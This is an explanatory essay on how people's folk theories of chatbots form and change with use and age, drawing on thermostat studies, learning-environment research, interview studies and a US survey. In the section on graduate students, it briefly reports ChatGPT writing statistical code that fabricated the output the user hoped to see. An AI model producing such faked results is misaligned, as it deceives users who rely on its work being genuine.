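# How people's ideas about chatbots change with long use and differ by age

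## What a folk theory of a chatbot is and how its accuracy can be judged

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Most chatbots in use in 2026, including ChatGPT, run on a large language model, a program that a company trains on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then trains further to answer as an assistant. People who use chatbots seldom study how they work. They form their own explanations, which affect what they ask, what they believe and what they check. Researchers in psychology and human-computer interaction collect these explanations and compare them with how the systems work. They also study whether the explanations improve with experience and differ by age.

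Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to repair a nine-year-old dishwasher that has begun to leak. The chatbot replies that they should replace it because such machines last about ten years and the repair would cost close to half the price of a new one.

A user may think the chatbot looked the answer up, as a search engine would. That user expects the ten-year figure to come from a page, may ask for the page or wonder how old it is, and would be surprised to learn that there isn't one. A user who thinks the chatbot composed the reply from learned patterns would not be surprised, because ten years is the kind of figure that tends to turn up in sentences about dishwashers. This user thinks the figure may well be right but checks it elsewhere, since the chatbot could give a different verdict tomorrow. A third user may think the chatbot understood the question and has an opinion. That user treats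 the reply as advice, argues with it, asks whether it fits the circumstances, and perhaps wonders whose side the chatbot is on.

*The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative patterns in chatbot replies, found that some participants took flattering or authoritative answers as attempts by the system to persuade them. Such interpretations can affect whether people blame the model, its designers or themselves. According to the literature review in *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro found that people with a computing background or long use treated a nonsensical reply as an error and carried on, while novices thought the model had produced it of its own accord and found it uncanny. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of a computing background from that of long use.

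### Folk theories and mental models

A folk theory is an ordinary person's informal explanation of how something works, which they use to predict what it will do and decide how to act. The term comes from cognitive science and reached chatbot research through studies of social media. In *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds*, DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues (2018) interviewed 28 users about how Facebook, Twitter or Instagram decides who sees a post. They judge a folk theory by its usefulness, so one that gets people what they want is good enough, even if an engineer would disagree with it. They also cite experiments in which such theories were fragmentary and not very consistent. In *Into the black box*, Li, Kim and Lou (2026) ran focus groups and found that laypeople built their theories of chatbots from terms such as "machine learning", their own trials with the chatbot,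 and analogies with familiar objects.

Calling a theory "folk" is not a judgement on the person who holds it. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, points out that the same researcher can hold both informal and technical accounts. Phrases like "stochastic parrot" began as parts of careful arguments and became folk theories when people reused them as complete accounts of what language models are.

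A mental model is a person's working picture of a particular system, which they can run in their head to predict what the system will do. *Mental Models, Psychology of* (Gentner, 2002) describes interviews about home heating that turned up two models of the thermostat. Some people thought of it as a valve, like a tap, so that a higher setting makes the furnace work harder. Others thought of it as a threshold, with the furnace running at one rate until the house reaches the chosen temperature. The threshold model is correct for most household systems. Thermostat records from real homes matched both models. Some families set the dial twice a day, while others constantly turned it up and down and used much more fuel. Yet a house run on the valve model still gets warm, which is all its owner wanted, so a false theory can pass the usefulness test for years.

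The terms "folk theory" and "mental model" overlap, and Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, complain that researchers often swap one for the other. Gentner treats mental models as more specific, and DeVito and colleagues call folk theories less formal and more expansive. It helps to think of a folk theory as the explanatory part of a mental model. For example, a person's mental model of ChatGPT may include the fact that it answers the same question differently on different days, and their folk theory is their explanation of why this happens.

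### Knowing what it does and knowing how

Functional knowledge is knowing what a system does and when it fails, while mechanism knowledge is knowing how it works. A person can have either without the other. The National Academies report *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction* describes users of an old mainframe system who printed their files by typing long strings of commands from memory, with no idea what the strings did. The opposite case is common with chatbots. Someone who can explain that the model predicts the next word may not know whether a particular chatbot can search the web or what sort of question it tends to get wrong.

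Knowing how a chatbot works can even mislead users if they know only part of the mechanism. Lin accepts that language models are next-word predictors but objects to concluding that they are "just autocomplete". GeneGPT, a system that connected a language model to genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a test of genetics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. A user who reasoned from word prediction alone would have expected far too little of it. In practice, users most need some sense of a system's limits. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of research on how AI systems explain themselves, includes those limits in its description of a good mental model, and links users' mental models to their trust in a system and reliance on it.

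Experiments can test, in part, how the two kinds of knowledge are related. In *Tell Me More?* (2012), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues gave 62 adults aged 18 to 35 an internet radio service that chose songs and adjusted to feedback. Everyone had a 15-minute lesson in the controls. A randomly chosen half had another 15 minutes on how the program worked internally, such as how it decides that two artists are similar. All participants then answered six questions about which of four actions would make a station do what they wanted, and answered them again after using the service at home for five days. The score combined correctness with confidence and ran from −24 to +24.

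The group that had learned the mechanism scored higher on both days, and neither group's average changed significantly over the five days of use in between. So the extra lesson improved people's functional knowledge, meaning their predictions about what the controls would do. These results may not carry over to chatbots, because five days is short, the researchers asked for only two hours of listening, and participants weren't told which of their answers were wrong. But they fit a remark in UC Irvine's course notes *Mental models* that models of a system's inner structure are hard to acquire from use alone.

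### How a chatbot of late 2026 produces a reply

Judging a user's explanation of a chatbot requires knowing, at least in outline, how the chatbot works. In the first stage of training, before anyone uses the chatbot, the developer's software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and has the model repeatedly predict the next one. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". The early predictions are close to random. After each one, the software slightly adjusts the model's weights, the large set of numbers that determines its output, and the predictions improve. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of training text for that model, which the company released in September 2026. The sources include Common Crawl (a public archive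 of web pages), material from partner organisations, text that people wrote for training, and text that earlier models generated.

After training, only the weights remain. OpenAI's *Approach to data and AI* describes models as "learning machines, not databases", and the company says on its help page that the model keeps no copies of its training text. This account is slightly too simple. Lin agrees that most output recombines patterns from many sources, but notes that models can reproduce pieces of their training text, especially famous passages and boilerplate. A user who pictures a giant lookup table is therefore mostly wrong, but will occasionally get a result that looks as if it came from one.

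Next the developer trains the model as an assistant, using examples of instructions with good responses and people's preferences between answers. This changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, and Lin warns against picturing the training as a polite filter over a neutral core. Current models also learn to write out their reasoning. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model is trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to produce a long chain of thought before it answers, where it can try different approaches and catch mistakes.

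When the user asks about the dishwasher, the product assembles a context from the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, and anything else it is set up to include. The model uses this context to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The choice usually involves some chance, so the same question can get different answers. A likely continuation can also be false, so the process can produce a fabrication (often called a hallucination), a false statement that a chatbot presents as fact.

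The model can output a request for a web search or a calculation instead of text for the user. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth* lists search, data analysis and "deep research" among the tools a user may have, depending on the plan. The 27 October 2026 entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) lists new connections to a user's iCloud mail and calendar, so a reply can also draw on the user's own appointments.

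Memory causes particular confusion because the word covers several things. Lin distinguishes between information in the model's weights, which stay fixed during use; information in the current context, which the model can use only while it remains there; and information the product stores outside the model, such as a user profile, and feeds back in when needed. A user who believes that the chatbot learns from their conversations is wrong if they mean that its weights change during the chat, but may be right if they mean that the product adds to a stored profile. They may also be right about later models, because OpenAI may use ChatGPT conversations for training, subject to users' settings.

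### A yardstick that moves

The same chatbot can now both look up information and compose text, so the correct explanation of its answer to the dishwasher question depends on whether it ran a search that time. If it did, the ten-year figure may well come from a web page, and the model composed the sentences around it. If it didn't, the model generated the figure from its weights.

The launch-era text of OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT*, a help page for new users, described a chatbot with no internet connection and limited knowledge of events after 2021, so the folk theory that "it looks things up" was mostly wrong in late 2022. On 28 September 2023 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could browse the internet and link to its sources, as Rappler's *ChatGPT no longer limited to data before September 2021* (2023) reported. The change affects both whether that theory is accurate and how accurate the chatbot's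 answers are. Lin cites a test of up-to-date factual knowledge in which adding search results improved the accuracy of GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, by 32.6 to 49.0 percent.

Survey answers about chatbots are hard to score because the products change, so a person's accuracy can change even when their beliefs don't. Someone who said in 2022 that ChatGPT looks things up on the web, and still says so in 2026, has become more accurate. Someone who correctly said in 2022 that it cannot search, and still believes that, has become less accurate. Each answer has to be scored against the product as it was at the time, and ideally against the version and settings the respondent uses. The wording of the question also matters. "It searches the web" is now true of many replies, but "it retrieves stored answers from a database" is still a poor description of how the model itself works. If a survey reports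 a single percentage for people who think chatbots look up their answers, that figure can mix both beliefs.

Folk theories are also hard to measure. Sanchez and colleagues list interviews, thinking aloud, comprehension scales, prediction tests, drawings and card sorting. Each method makes different assumptions about what a mental model is, so the results are hard to compare. Gentner warns that people often cannot put their knowledge fully into words and may hold inconsistent models without noticing. In one study, novices gave quite different explanations for a towel drying in the sun and a puddle evaporating. A chatbot user could likewise believe that the chatbot looks up facts but gives its own opinion when asked for advice, and a questionnaire that allows only one answer would miss this.

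Predictions are easier to check. Sanchez and colleagues give the example of a programmer who believes that a coding agent, a chatbot that works directly on the files in a project, cannot read the files named in a `.gitignore`. A `.gitignore` lists files to leave out of the project's shared history, but it does not by itself stop the agent from opening them. The programmer's belief can be tested, and acting on it may send confidential data to an outside company.

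### Minds, trust and reliance

No such test exists for the belief that a chatbot has feelings. Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits to something that is not human, and mind perception is the judgement of how far something can feel (experience) and how far it can think, plan and act (agency). *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) describes the ELIZA effect, the tendency to credit a system that converses with much more complicated abilities than it has. The effect is named after an early chatbot that used simple pattern matching to turn users' statements into suggestive questions. The paper argues that ChatGPT's descriptions of itself encourage this tendency.

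Researchers can count it as an error when someone overestimates what a chatbot can do. They cannot simply do the same when someone attributes a mind to it, because philosophers and scientists still dispute whether chatbots have experiences. Staying neutral on this question is hard. Lin, for example, describes current models as lacking consciousness and human-like understanding, yet says that the framework does not settle whether they genuinely understand or deserve moral standing. Researchers can still measure how such attributions change and check the practical beliefs that come with them, such as the belief that the chatbot will remember a promise next week.

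Users' trust can also be judged by whether it is calibrated, meaning that it rises and falls with how reliable the system is at the task in hand. Overreliance is accepting a system's output when it is wrong. A user who doubts every reply equally is not calibrated either, and will waste time on the sound ones. A simple mental model does not guarantee calibrated trust. In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 21 people went through a hotel booking with both ChatGPT and Google's Gemini and drew where their data went. Participants had a simpler and more uniform picture of ChatGPT, which passed the booking to another company's service, than of Gemini, which used Google's own, and they trusted the ChatGPT arrangement more. Twenty-one interviews cannot establish that the simpler picture caused the greater trust. If it did, participants were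 basing their trust on simplicity, which is not evidence of how either company handles data.

### What one survey can show about change, and what repeated measurement adds

When people of different ages give different answers, the difference may come from their age (an age effect), the year in which researchers ask them (a period effect) or the year they were born (a cohort effect). Older adults in 2026 might explain chatbots differently because of their stage of life, or because they grew up with other machines and will keep comparing chatbots to them. The three effects are hard to separate because any two of age, survey year and birth year determine the third.

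A cross-sectional survey collects answers from different people at one time. It can show that frequent users hold more accurate theories than occasional users, but it can't show that use made their theories more accurate. Perhaps people who understood chatbots better found them more useful and so used them more, or people with mistaken expectations gave up early. Repeating the survey each year with new respondents shows whether the population's answers are changing, but not which people changed their minds. The population of users also changes between surveys, which could affect the answers.

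A longitudinal study measures the same people repeatedly, so it can detect individual changes that group averages miss. In the radio experiment, the averages barely moved, but some participants' scores rose, and those who improved most were significantly more likely to get the service working to their satisfaction. This method still doesn't isolate the effect of use, because over a year the product and the news change, and some participants drop out, possibly the disappointed ones. Repeating a question may also prompt people to think it over. In *Children's Mental Models of Generative Visual and Text Based AI Models*, Kosoy, Jeong and colleagues (2024) questioned 15 children about AI before and after a single session with ChatGPT and an image generator. Without a similar group that answered twice but did something else in between, a shift in the answers could come from the session or from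 the second round of questions.

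## Why experience might correct a mistaken idea or leave it in place

People who use a chatbot every day constantly make predictions about it, mostly without noticing. Someone who asks it for a museum's opening hours, for example, expects the hours it gives to be correct. If the museum is shut when they arrive, the prediction has failed, and they have a reason to rethink where those hours came from. After a few hundred such episodes, one would expect users to have dropped their worst ideas about the chatbot. People learn a good deal about cars, ovens and colleagues this way, without any lessons.

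Experience can correct a mistaken idea about a chatbot only if the user expects something definite, finds out that it didn't happen, and blames the idea rather than something else, such as an error on a website. Some uses meet these conditions much better than others. A programmer who asks for code and runs it may learn within seconds that it fails, but someone who asks for a summary of a report because they have no time to read it will probably never learn what the summary got wrong.

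### How much depends on noticing errors

Suppose a user considers two theories of a chatbot equally likely. Under the lookup theory, the chatbot copies its answers from reliable pages and gets 99 in 100 right. Under the generation theory, it composes them from learned patterns and gets 95 in 100 right. The user asks 100 questions, and the chatbot gets five wrong.

Each answer changes the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that result under one theory divided by its probability under the other. A wrong answer has a probability of 0.05 under the generation theory and 0.01 under the lookup theory, so each one the user notices multiplies the odds in favour of generation by 5. A right answer multiplies them by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, which is a slight push towards lookup. The result depends on how many of the five errors the user notices, if they count the rest as right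 answers:

| Errors noticed | Factor from wrong answers | Factor from answers counted as right | Final odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5⁵ = 3,125 | (0.95/0.99)⁹⁵ ≈ 0.0199 | about 62 to 1 for generation |
| 3 | 5³ = 125 | (0.95/0.99)⁹⁷ ≈ 0.0183 | about 2.3 to 1 for generation |
| 2 | 5² = 25 | (0.95/0.99)⁹⁸ ≈ 0.0176 | about 2.3 to 1 for lookup |
| 1 | 5 | (0.95/0.99)⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0169 | about 12 to 1 for lookup |

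The user who notices one error reasons correctly from what they saw and still ends up fairly sure of the wrong theory. Another 100 questions with the same result would raise the odds for lookup to about 141 to 1. This happens because the user counts unchecked answers as right. If they had checked 20 answers, found one error and ignored the other 80, the odds would have been about 2.3 to 1 for generation.

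Real users don't attach error rates to their theories. The two theories also need not predict different rates, although the example assumes they do. A person who thinks the chatbot looks up its answers can always blame an error on a bad web page. If they expect bad pages about 5 percent of the time, counting errors will never distinguish the two theories, however carefully they check.

Users of current models also have few errors to notice. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try. When a model had to answer correctly across repeated runs and close variants of a question, the same five averaged 85.8 percent. People normally ask a question only once, so their experience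 resembles the single-try figure, and they don't see the runs that would have given a different answer. If 3 in 100 answers were wrong at random, more than half of users would get no wrong answers to their first 20 questions.

These percentages don't measure error rates in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one of five models had failed. Visual perception was also involved in 73 percent of the wrong answers, so someone who only types text may see fewer mistakes on questions this easy. That doesn't apply to questions about obscure facts, where the user is also less likely to spot a mistake.

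People do hear about bad answers that chatbots give other people. The researchers began their collection with widely shared social media posts that showed a new model failing at something elementary. But people share such posts because the failure is absurd, and a user who learns from them may expect ridiculous mistakes and overlook plausible ones. Even a user who could spot errors may stop looking for them, as operators of reliable automated equipment tend to do. Others may notice errors but forgive them, as some long-term chatbot users do.

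### Settings that teach the wrong lesson

In 2001 the psychologist Robin Hogarth introduced the idea of wicked learning environments, in which feedback is poor, misleading or missing. His example was a physician in early twentieth-century New York who was known for diagnosing typhoid before anyone else could. The physician felt patients' tongues to make his diagnoses, and he was always right because his hands carried the infection from one patient to the next. In a kind environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful, and people can connect it to the judgement it bears on.

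To explain why experience corrects some mistaken ideas and not others, Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, compare the situation in which people learn something with the one in which they apply it. For example, a personnel manager who hires by test score never sees how the rejected candidates would have performed, so part of the evidence about the test is missing. Similarly, a chatbot user sees the consequences of some answers and not of others. When the mismatch between the two situations is systematic, they note, seeing more cases may not help, as with the 141 to 1 in the invented example.

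The hot-stove effect, one of the biases they list, concerns people who give up after a bad result. A manager who tries a new process, gets a bad result and never tries it again will not find out whether that result was typical. The same is true of a person who catches a chatbot in a mistake in the first week and stops asking it that kind of question. Excessive distrust may therefore be harder to correct than excessive trust, at least where errors are easy to see, because only trusting users keep collecting evidence.

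Whether a chatbot is a kind or a wicked learning environment depends mostly on what someone uses it for. The same person can get good feedback on whether its code and recipes work but almost none on whether its legal answers are right, and may trust what it says about their tenancy agreement because its recipes turned out well.

### A wrong theory that works

Even good feedback won't correct a mistaken theory whose predictions come true. The classic example is the valve theory of the thermostat, which holds that a higher setting makes a house heat up faster. Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, identified it in interviews in Michigan, including detailed ones with 12 people. He also cites a study of 38 new houses in Wales, where 62 percent of residents thought that turning the thermostat up full would warm a cold house sooner. From these and one other small study, he estimated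 that between a quarter and a half of Americans used at least part of the valve theory.

Kempton found that the theory gets quite a lot right. It leads people to turn the heat up when the weather turns colder, which makes sense in many houses because some rooms lose heat faster than the thermostat registers. It also leads someone who comes in from the cold to set the dial high for a while. The furnace runs no faster, but clothes, walls and furniture warm up more slowly than the air, so the extra heat does make the person comfortable sooner. The theory also correctly predicts that a lower setting uses less fuel. One woman's husband, who held the more accurate theory that the thermostat switches the furnace on and off, wrongly argued that turning the heat down at night saved nothing because the furnace would have to make up the difference in the morning.

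The comparison makes the valve theory look slightly better than it is, because a cold person who holds the on-off theory can also set the dial higher for half an hour. Still, the people Kempton interviewed had little reason to change their minds. The valve theory's drawback was mainly the bother of constant adjustment. Kempton makes a more cautious claim about fuel than Gentner's later summary does. He says frequent adjustment wastes energy only if someone forgets to turn the dial back down.

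Kempton's best example was Bill, a well-educated man in his thirties who compared the thermostat to a car's accelerator. Bill had noticed that his parents' furnace went on and off by itself during the night, which a valve would not do. He concluded that his parents had a more sophisticated kind of thermostat. Seven months later he told Kempton that he had only worked out under questioning that a thermostat regulates itself, had then forgotten it, and had probably gone back to his old habits. Three other people told Kempton that they had repeatedly failed to talk a husband or wife out of the valve theory. This evidence is anecdotal, but it is easy to imagine chatbot users explaining away contrary evidence as Bill did.

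A user who thinks that a chatbot looks everything up and a user who thinks that it generates answers from patterns in its training text will both expect it to do well on famous subjects and badly on obscure ones. The first user can explain an invented reference as an error in the database, and an answer that changes from one day to the next as the result of an update. The mistaken idea causes them trouble only occasionally, for instance when they spend an afternoon looking for a book that doesn't exist.

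Kempton also reports that people who can see a heating system operating choose the on-off theory on their own. Some chatbots now show part of their mechanism by listing the pages they searched. Users who see this list might learn to tell a searched answer from a generated one, or they might equally conclude that every answer comes from a search.

### Feeling that one understands

People may also keep a poor explanation because they haven't noticed how little it explains. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their experiments, in which participants rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. The participants then wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of the items, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation,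 and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell once they had tried to explain. People overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta.

Part of the reason may be that people confuse functional knowledge with mechanism knowledge. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker. They want instructions, not an account of short-range radio waves, but in English the same question can ask for either. People who use a chatbot daily get a lot of practice at getting what they want from it, and they could easily mistake this skill for an understanding of how it produces answers.

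Chatbots may also add to the illusion by being easy to consult. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people feel they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI. If so, users who can ask a chatbot at any time how chatbots work may feel that they more or less know already.

Ordinary use never requires people to write out a causal explanation, so it never dispels their illusion of understanding. But a mistaken theory can last without overconfidence. Bill called himself ignorant about thermostats, and Kempton found that people who held the valve theory were generally insecure about it. They kept using it anyway, since doubting it didn't give them a better one.

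### When lessons don't help

Research on conceptual change, which studies how learners replace one explanation with another, suggests that teaching often fails to correct mistaken ideas that experience has left in place. Kempton describes McCloskey's 1983 finding that people's everyday ideas about motion resembled a theory popular between the fourteenth and sixteenth centuries, before Newton. Students kept these ideas through formal training in physics, reinterpreting what they heard in class to fit what they already believed. Their instructors usually didn't know that the students already had a theory.

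This could happen with chatbots. A person who pictures a database hears that a company trained its model on web pages and takes this to mean that the company stored the pages inside it, so they learn the word "trained" but keep the old theory. Kempton's explanation for the difficulty is that people can correct some theories by adding to them but have to replace others. Someone with a simple on-off theory of the thermostat can add details until it matches the engineer's account, whereas someone with the valve theory eventually has to give it up and start again. The database theory of language models seems to be the kind people have to replace, while "it predicts the next word" seems to be the kind they can add to.

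The education researcher Andrea diSessa doubted that people hold theories in this sense. He argued that their everyday ideas about physics are a loose collection of fragments, each prompted by a particular situation. Kempton thought his own interviews showed more connected ideas than that. If diSessa's description fits chatbot users better, they would have no single theory to overturn, and a lesson could correct one idea without changing related ones. A lesson can also make people overconfident. According to *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, learners seem especially prone to overestimate their understanding when someone explains something to them.

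### Why a chatbot may go on seeming human

Hardly any reply from a chatbot could show that a belief about its mind is false, so it is more useful to ask what leads people to anthropomorphise and whether use changes those influences. *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) proposes three: how readily knowledge about people comes to mind and seems to apply, how much someone wants to explain and predict the thing's behaviour, and how much they want company.

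Long use could affect the causes of anthropomorphism differently. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, which applies the theory to robots, lists voice and gestures among the features that bring knowledge of people to mind. Fluent conversation presumably does the same, and a chatbot stays fluent however long someone uses it. The wish to predict what the chatbot will do should matter less as the user learns what to expect. *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic* describes an experiment in which Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues had people read about gadgets that worked either predictably or unpredictably. The readers anthropomorphised the unpredictable ones more. However, the same article notes that treating a thing as human makes it seem more predictable. A user who explains a chatbot's behaviour by deciding that it was "in a bad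 mood" may not look for another explanation.

The wish for company depends more on the user's life than on the technology, though the product can encourage it. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Long-term Measurements* that memory across sessions and personalisation probably make a chatbot seem more real to its users. Their paper is a research proposal and does not measure the effect, but both features have more information to draw on the longer someone uses the product.

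### A chatbot that adapts and a product that changes

A chatbot composes its reply from a context that includes the user's own words, so what users believe about it affects the evidence they see. Someone who opens with a greeting and an account of their day will tend to get a warm, personal answer, while someone who types three keywords will tend to get a list, so each finds the chatbot much as they expected. Pat Pataranutaporn, who co-wrote an experiment on such expectations, says in Ponjoan's *Trusting ChatGPT helps to improve it* that when people change their behaviour, the tool's behaviour changes too.

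Hogarth and colleagues count self-fulfilling predictions among their wicked environments. In their hiring example, candidates who score high on a test get excellent mentors, perform well, and so seem to confirm the test. If a chatbot stores a profile of the user, the effect could carry over from one conversation to the next. A user could detect the effect by writing in a different style than usual for a day, or by reading someone else's conversations, but few people have a reason to do either.

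Product updates cause a different problem, because they can make a true belief false. SimpleBench, a test of more than 200 questions, many of them trick questions, once reported that ordinary people beat every model on it. Its web page now shows that claim struck out and gives a human score of 83.7 percent, from nine participants. Anyone who learned from the test that chatbots fall for trick questions had good evidence at the time.

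Hogarth and colleagues describe the same problem for the personnel manager, who doesn't know that the local university has lowered its admission standards and that the strongest candidates no longer apply. They add that a changing environment can still be kind if people can learn the pattern of change, as they do with the seasons. Chatbot users may learn that newer models are generally better. This helps correct beliefs based on old failures, but it doesn't tell users which failures have been fixed.

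### What each mechanism predicts

Several of these mechanisms could leave a group's average accuracy flat for a year, so a flat average will not distinguish between them. They differ in which people should improve and what those people should get better at.

If using a chatbot is enough to correct mistaken ideas about it, each person's ideas should become more accurate over months of use, and fastest where errors are easy to notice. Programmers should therefore learn a chatbot's limits sooner than people who use it for summaries, even with equal hours of use. If unnoticed errors are the main obstacle, long use should raise confidence more than accuracy, and people who check answers or ask about subjects they know well should develop more accurate ideas than other users.

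On Kempton's account, users should drop the ideas that get them into trouble and keep the harmless ones, so their functional knowledge should improve while their explanations of the mechanism stay the same. If the illusion of explanatory depth applies to chatbots, heavy users should rate their understanding of chatbots higher than light users do, then lower that rating when asked to explain how chatbots work. McCloskey's findings on physics students suggest that people will learn words such as "training" but still expect the chatbot to fetch stored answers.

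How experience affects anthropomorphism should depend on why people see a mind in the chatbot. If they do so because they can't predict its behavior, they should do it less with experience, and perhaps more again after a puzzling update. If fluent conversation is enough to create the impression, experience should make little difference. If the main reason is a wish for company, loneliness should matter more than experience.

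If a chatbot adapts to its users, people who start with opposite expectations should disagree more after a year than they did at the beginning. Updates should cause mistakes that can be dated, because long-term users would be wrong about features that changed after they learned them, while newcomers would get those features right. In a survey about those features, long-term users would therefore be less accurate than newcomers, even if they had all learned correctly at first.

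## Interviews and surveys on how people think chatbots work

Researchers can study how people explain chatbots by interviewing a few dozen people at length or by asking a few thousand people fixed questions. In interviews, people give explanations that nobody would have thought to include in a questionnaire. Surveys can show how common an explanation is, but only if it is one of the listed answers.

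### What people imagine behind the screen

Li and colleagues ran focus groups with laypeople, who had theories about where a chatbot gets its knowledge and how it works, what it is like, and what they could expect from it. These theories shaped their strategies for dealing with the chatbot. Someone who takes "machine learning" to mean that the chatbot learns from every conversation, for instance, might patiently correct its mistakes, while someone who compares it to a search engine would have a reason to type keywords.

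In their hotel-booking study, Wang and colleagues focused on where people think their personal details go. The 21 participants, US adults aged 18 to 62 who had used chatbots before, drew diagrams and explained them as they drew. The researchers found four mental models of Gemini, which differ in the role the chatbot plays.

Four participants saw Gemini as a "key player" that collects the details, consults Google and completes the booking itself. One of them, a 25-year-old who worked in IT, also drew data going from Gemini to a question mark, which stood for recipients he couldn't name. He thought Google handled personal data more strictly than Gemini did, so his trust in Google didn't extend to the chatbot. Another four saw Gemini as a "medium", a window through which they dealt with Google, which did the real work. A 62-year-old university employee in this group was uneasy about giving a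 chatbot her card number but thought it was safe because she trusted Google.

Four more participants saw Gemini as a "representation" of Google, meaning that the two were the same thing. They applied their opinion of the company to the chatbot. One refused to give it payment details because of Google's record on privacy, and another saw little to worry about because she already knew Google. The remaining nine saw an "agent" that passes the request straight to a booking service, and their accounts left out the company behind the chatbot.

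When the same people drew ChatGPT, all 21 used the agent model. None of them included OpenAI in the flow of data, although it runs the chatbot and receives what users type. This gap in functional knowledge matters to anyone deciding whether to type in a card number. Frequent use did not prevent this gap, since all four participants who used chatbots daily left out OpenAI. Those four also held three different mental models of Gemini between them.

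The study's design may have encouraged the omission. One chatbot and its hotel service both carried Google's name, so participants had a reason to think about Google. In the ChatGPT task, the familiar name was Expedia, the travel company that supplied the hotel listings. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that company reputations influenced the drawings. They also gave participants the prompts to type, which kept the sessions comparable but made them less like ordinary use.

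### How people keep using a chatbot they distrust

Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, study how people keep working with a system that regularly fails them. Between May and September 2025, they held hour-long interviews with 36 graduate students at a US research university, 35 of whom used chatbots. They describe a cycle in which a student notices a risk after a failure, finds a way to limit it, and then finds a reason to accept the risk that remains. The next failure starts the cycle again.

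Within about two years, one doctoral student went from relying heavily on ChatGPT to write statistical code to using it less. One reason was a graph that stayed the same whatever data the student put in, because the code contained a function that generated the output the student had hoped to see. The student had accepted the code because it ran and drew a plausible graph, even though errors in code ought to show up quickly. Around the same time, the student spent two hours failing to get help from ChatGPT with another problem, then learned the method from documentation and videos in thirty minutes, and after that used the chatbot only as a last resort.

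The student's habits changed a good deal, but they explained the fake data by saying that the AI knew what they wanted to see. That is closer to a theory about a person than to one about a program that predicts text. This fits Kempton's account of thermostats, in which people learn what gets them into trouble without understanding the mechanism any better, though one student's recollection can only illustrate this pattern.

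Viana and colleagues found that many of the students saw the chatbot both as a tool and as something like a person. The instrumental view appeared in 28 interviews and the anthropomorphic view in 25, and in 20 the student switched between them. A doctoral student who spoke English as a foreign language called the chatbot "just a mathematical framework that gives me words based on probabilities", and gave this as the reason for not trusting it. The same student called it "he", thanked it, and felt bad about having been rude to it when it kept suggesting recipes with ingredients that weren't in the kitchen. The student knew that politeness didn't improve the answers.

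Of the 36 students, 35 described chatbots giving invented information, and 31 checked answers against a source other than a chatbot. Twenty-two had given up on chatbots for particular tasks. One stopped using them to find research papers because sorting out the invented ones took as long as searching by hand. That was sensible at the time, but it is also an example of the hot-stove effect, because the student won't find out if a later version does the job well.

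These counts partly reflect the questions. The interviewer asked when the model had made strange assumptions and whether students felt they were becoming more reliant on it, so failures and worries were bound to come up. Graduate students also have more training in checking sources than most people. Still, seventeen of the students justified their use partly by what their institution demanded, so frequent use reported in a survey need not mean that someone is satisfied with a chatbot or trusts it.

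### The Searchlight survey

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 US adults and published the full data. In *How do people think AI works?* (2026), the education researcher Punya Mishra reanalysed the answers about how chatbots work. About 30 percent of respondents used chatbots at least sometimes, and 42 percent had never used one.

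Most people (86 percent) knew that a chatbot writes and answers questions with text. Asked what it does when it answers, only 28 percent chose the correct option, "guessing what words should come next based on patterns it learned". The most common choice, at 45 percent, was "looking up the exact answer in a database". Another 21 percent thought that it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6 percent thought that a human in the background writes each answer.

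The 28 percent who chose word prediction are little evidence of knowledge, because random choice among four options would have produced 25 percent. Respondents were not choosing at random, though, since seven times as many chose the database as chose the hidden human. Regular users gave almost the same answers as everyone else, and 27 percent of them chose word prediction and 44 percent chose the database.

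Respondents also had to say what it means for an AI to hallucinate. 51 percent knew that it means making things up. Another 21 percent thought that the AI creates images in its mind, and 18 percent thought that too many questions overwhelm it. Non-users did slightly better than users, by 52 percent to 49. This gap is too small to interpret, although Mishra calls it interesting.

The survey's margin of error of plus or minus 3.2 points applies to percentages of the whole sample. A simple random sample of 2,301 people would have a margin of about 2.0 points, so after weighting this survey is about as precise as a random sample of 940. If users are the 30 percent who use chatbots at least sometimes, they make up about 280 of those 940, and everyone else about 660. The margin on the difference between groups of those sizes is about 7 points, so the true difference could be anything from a 10-point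 lead for non-users to a 4-point lead for users. Without adjusting for weighting, the margin would still be about 4.5 points.

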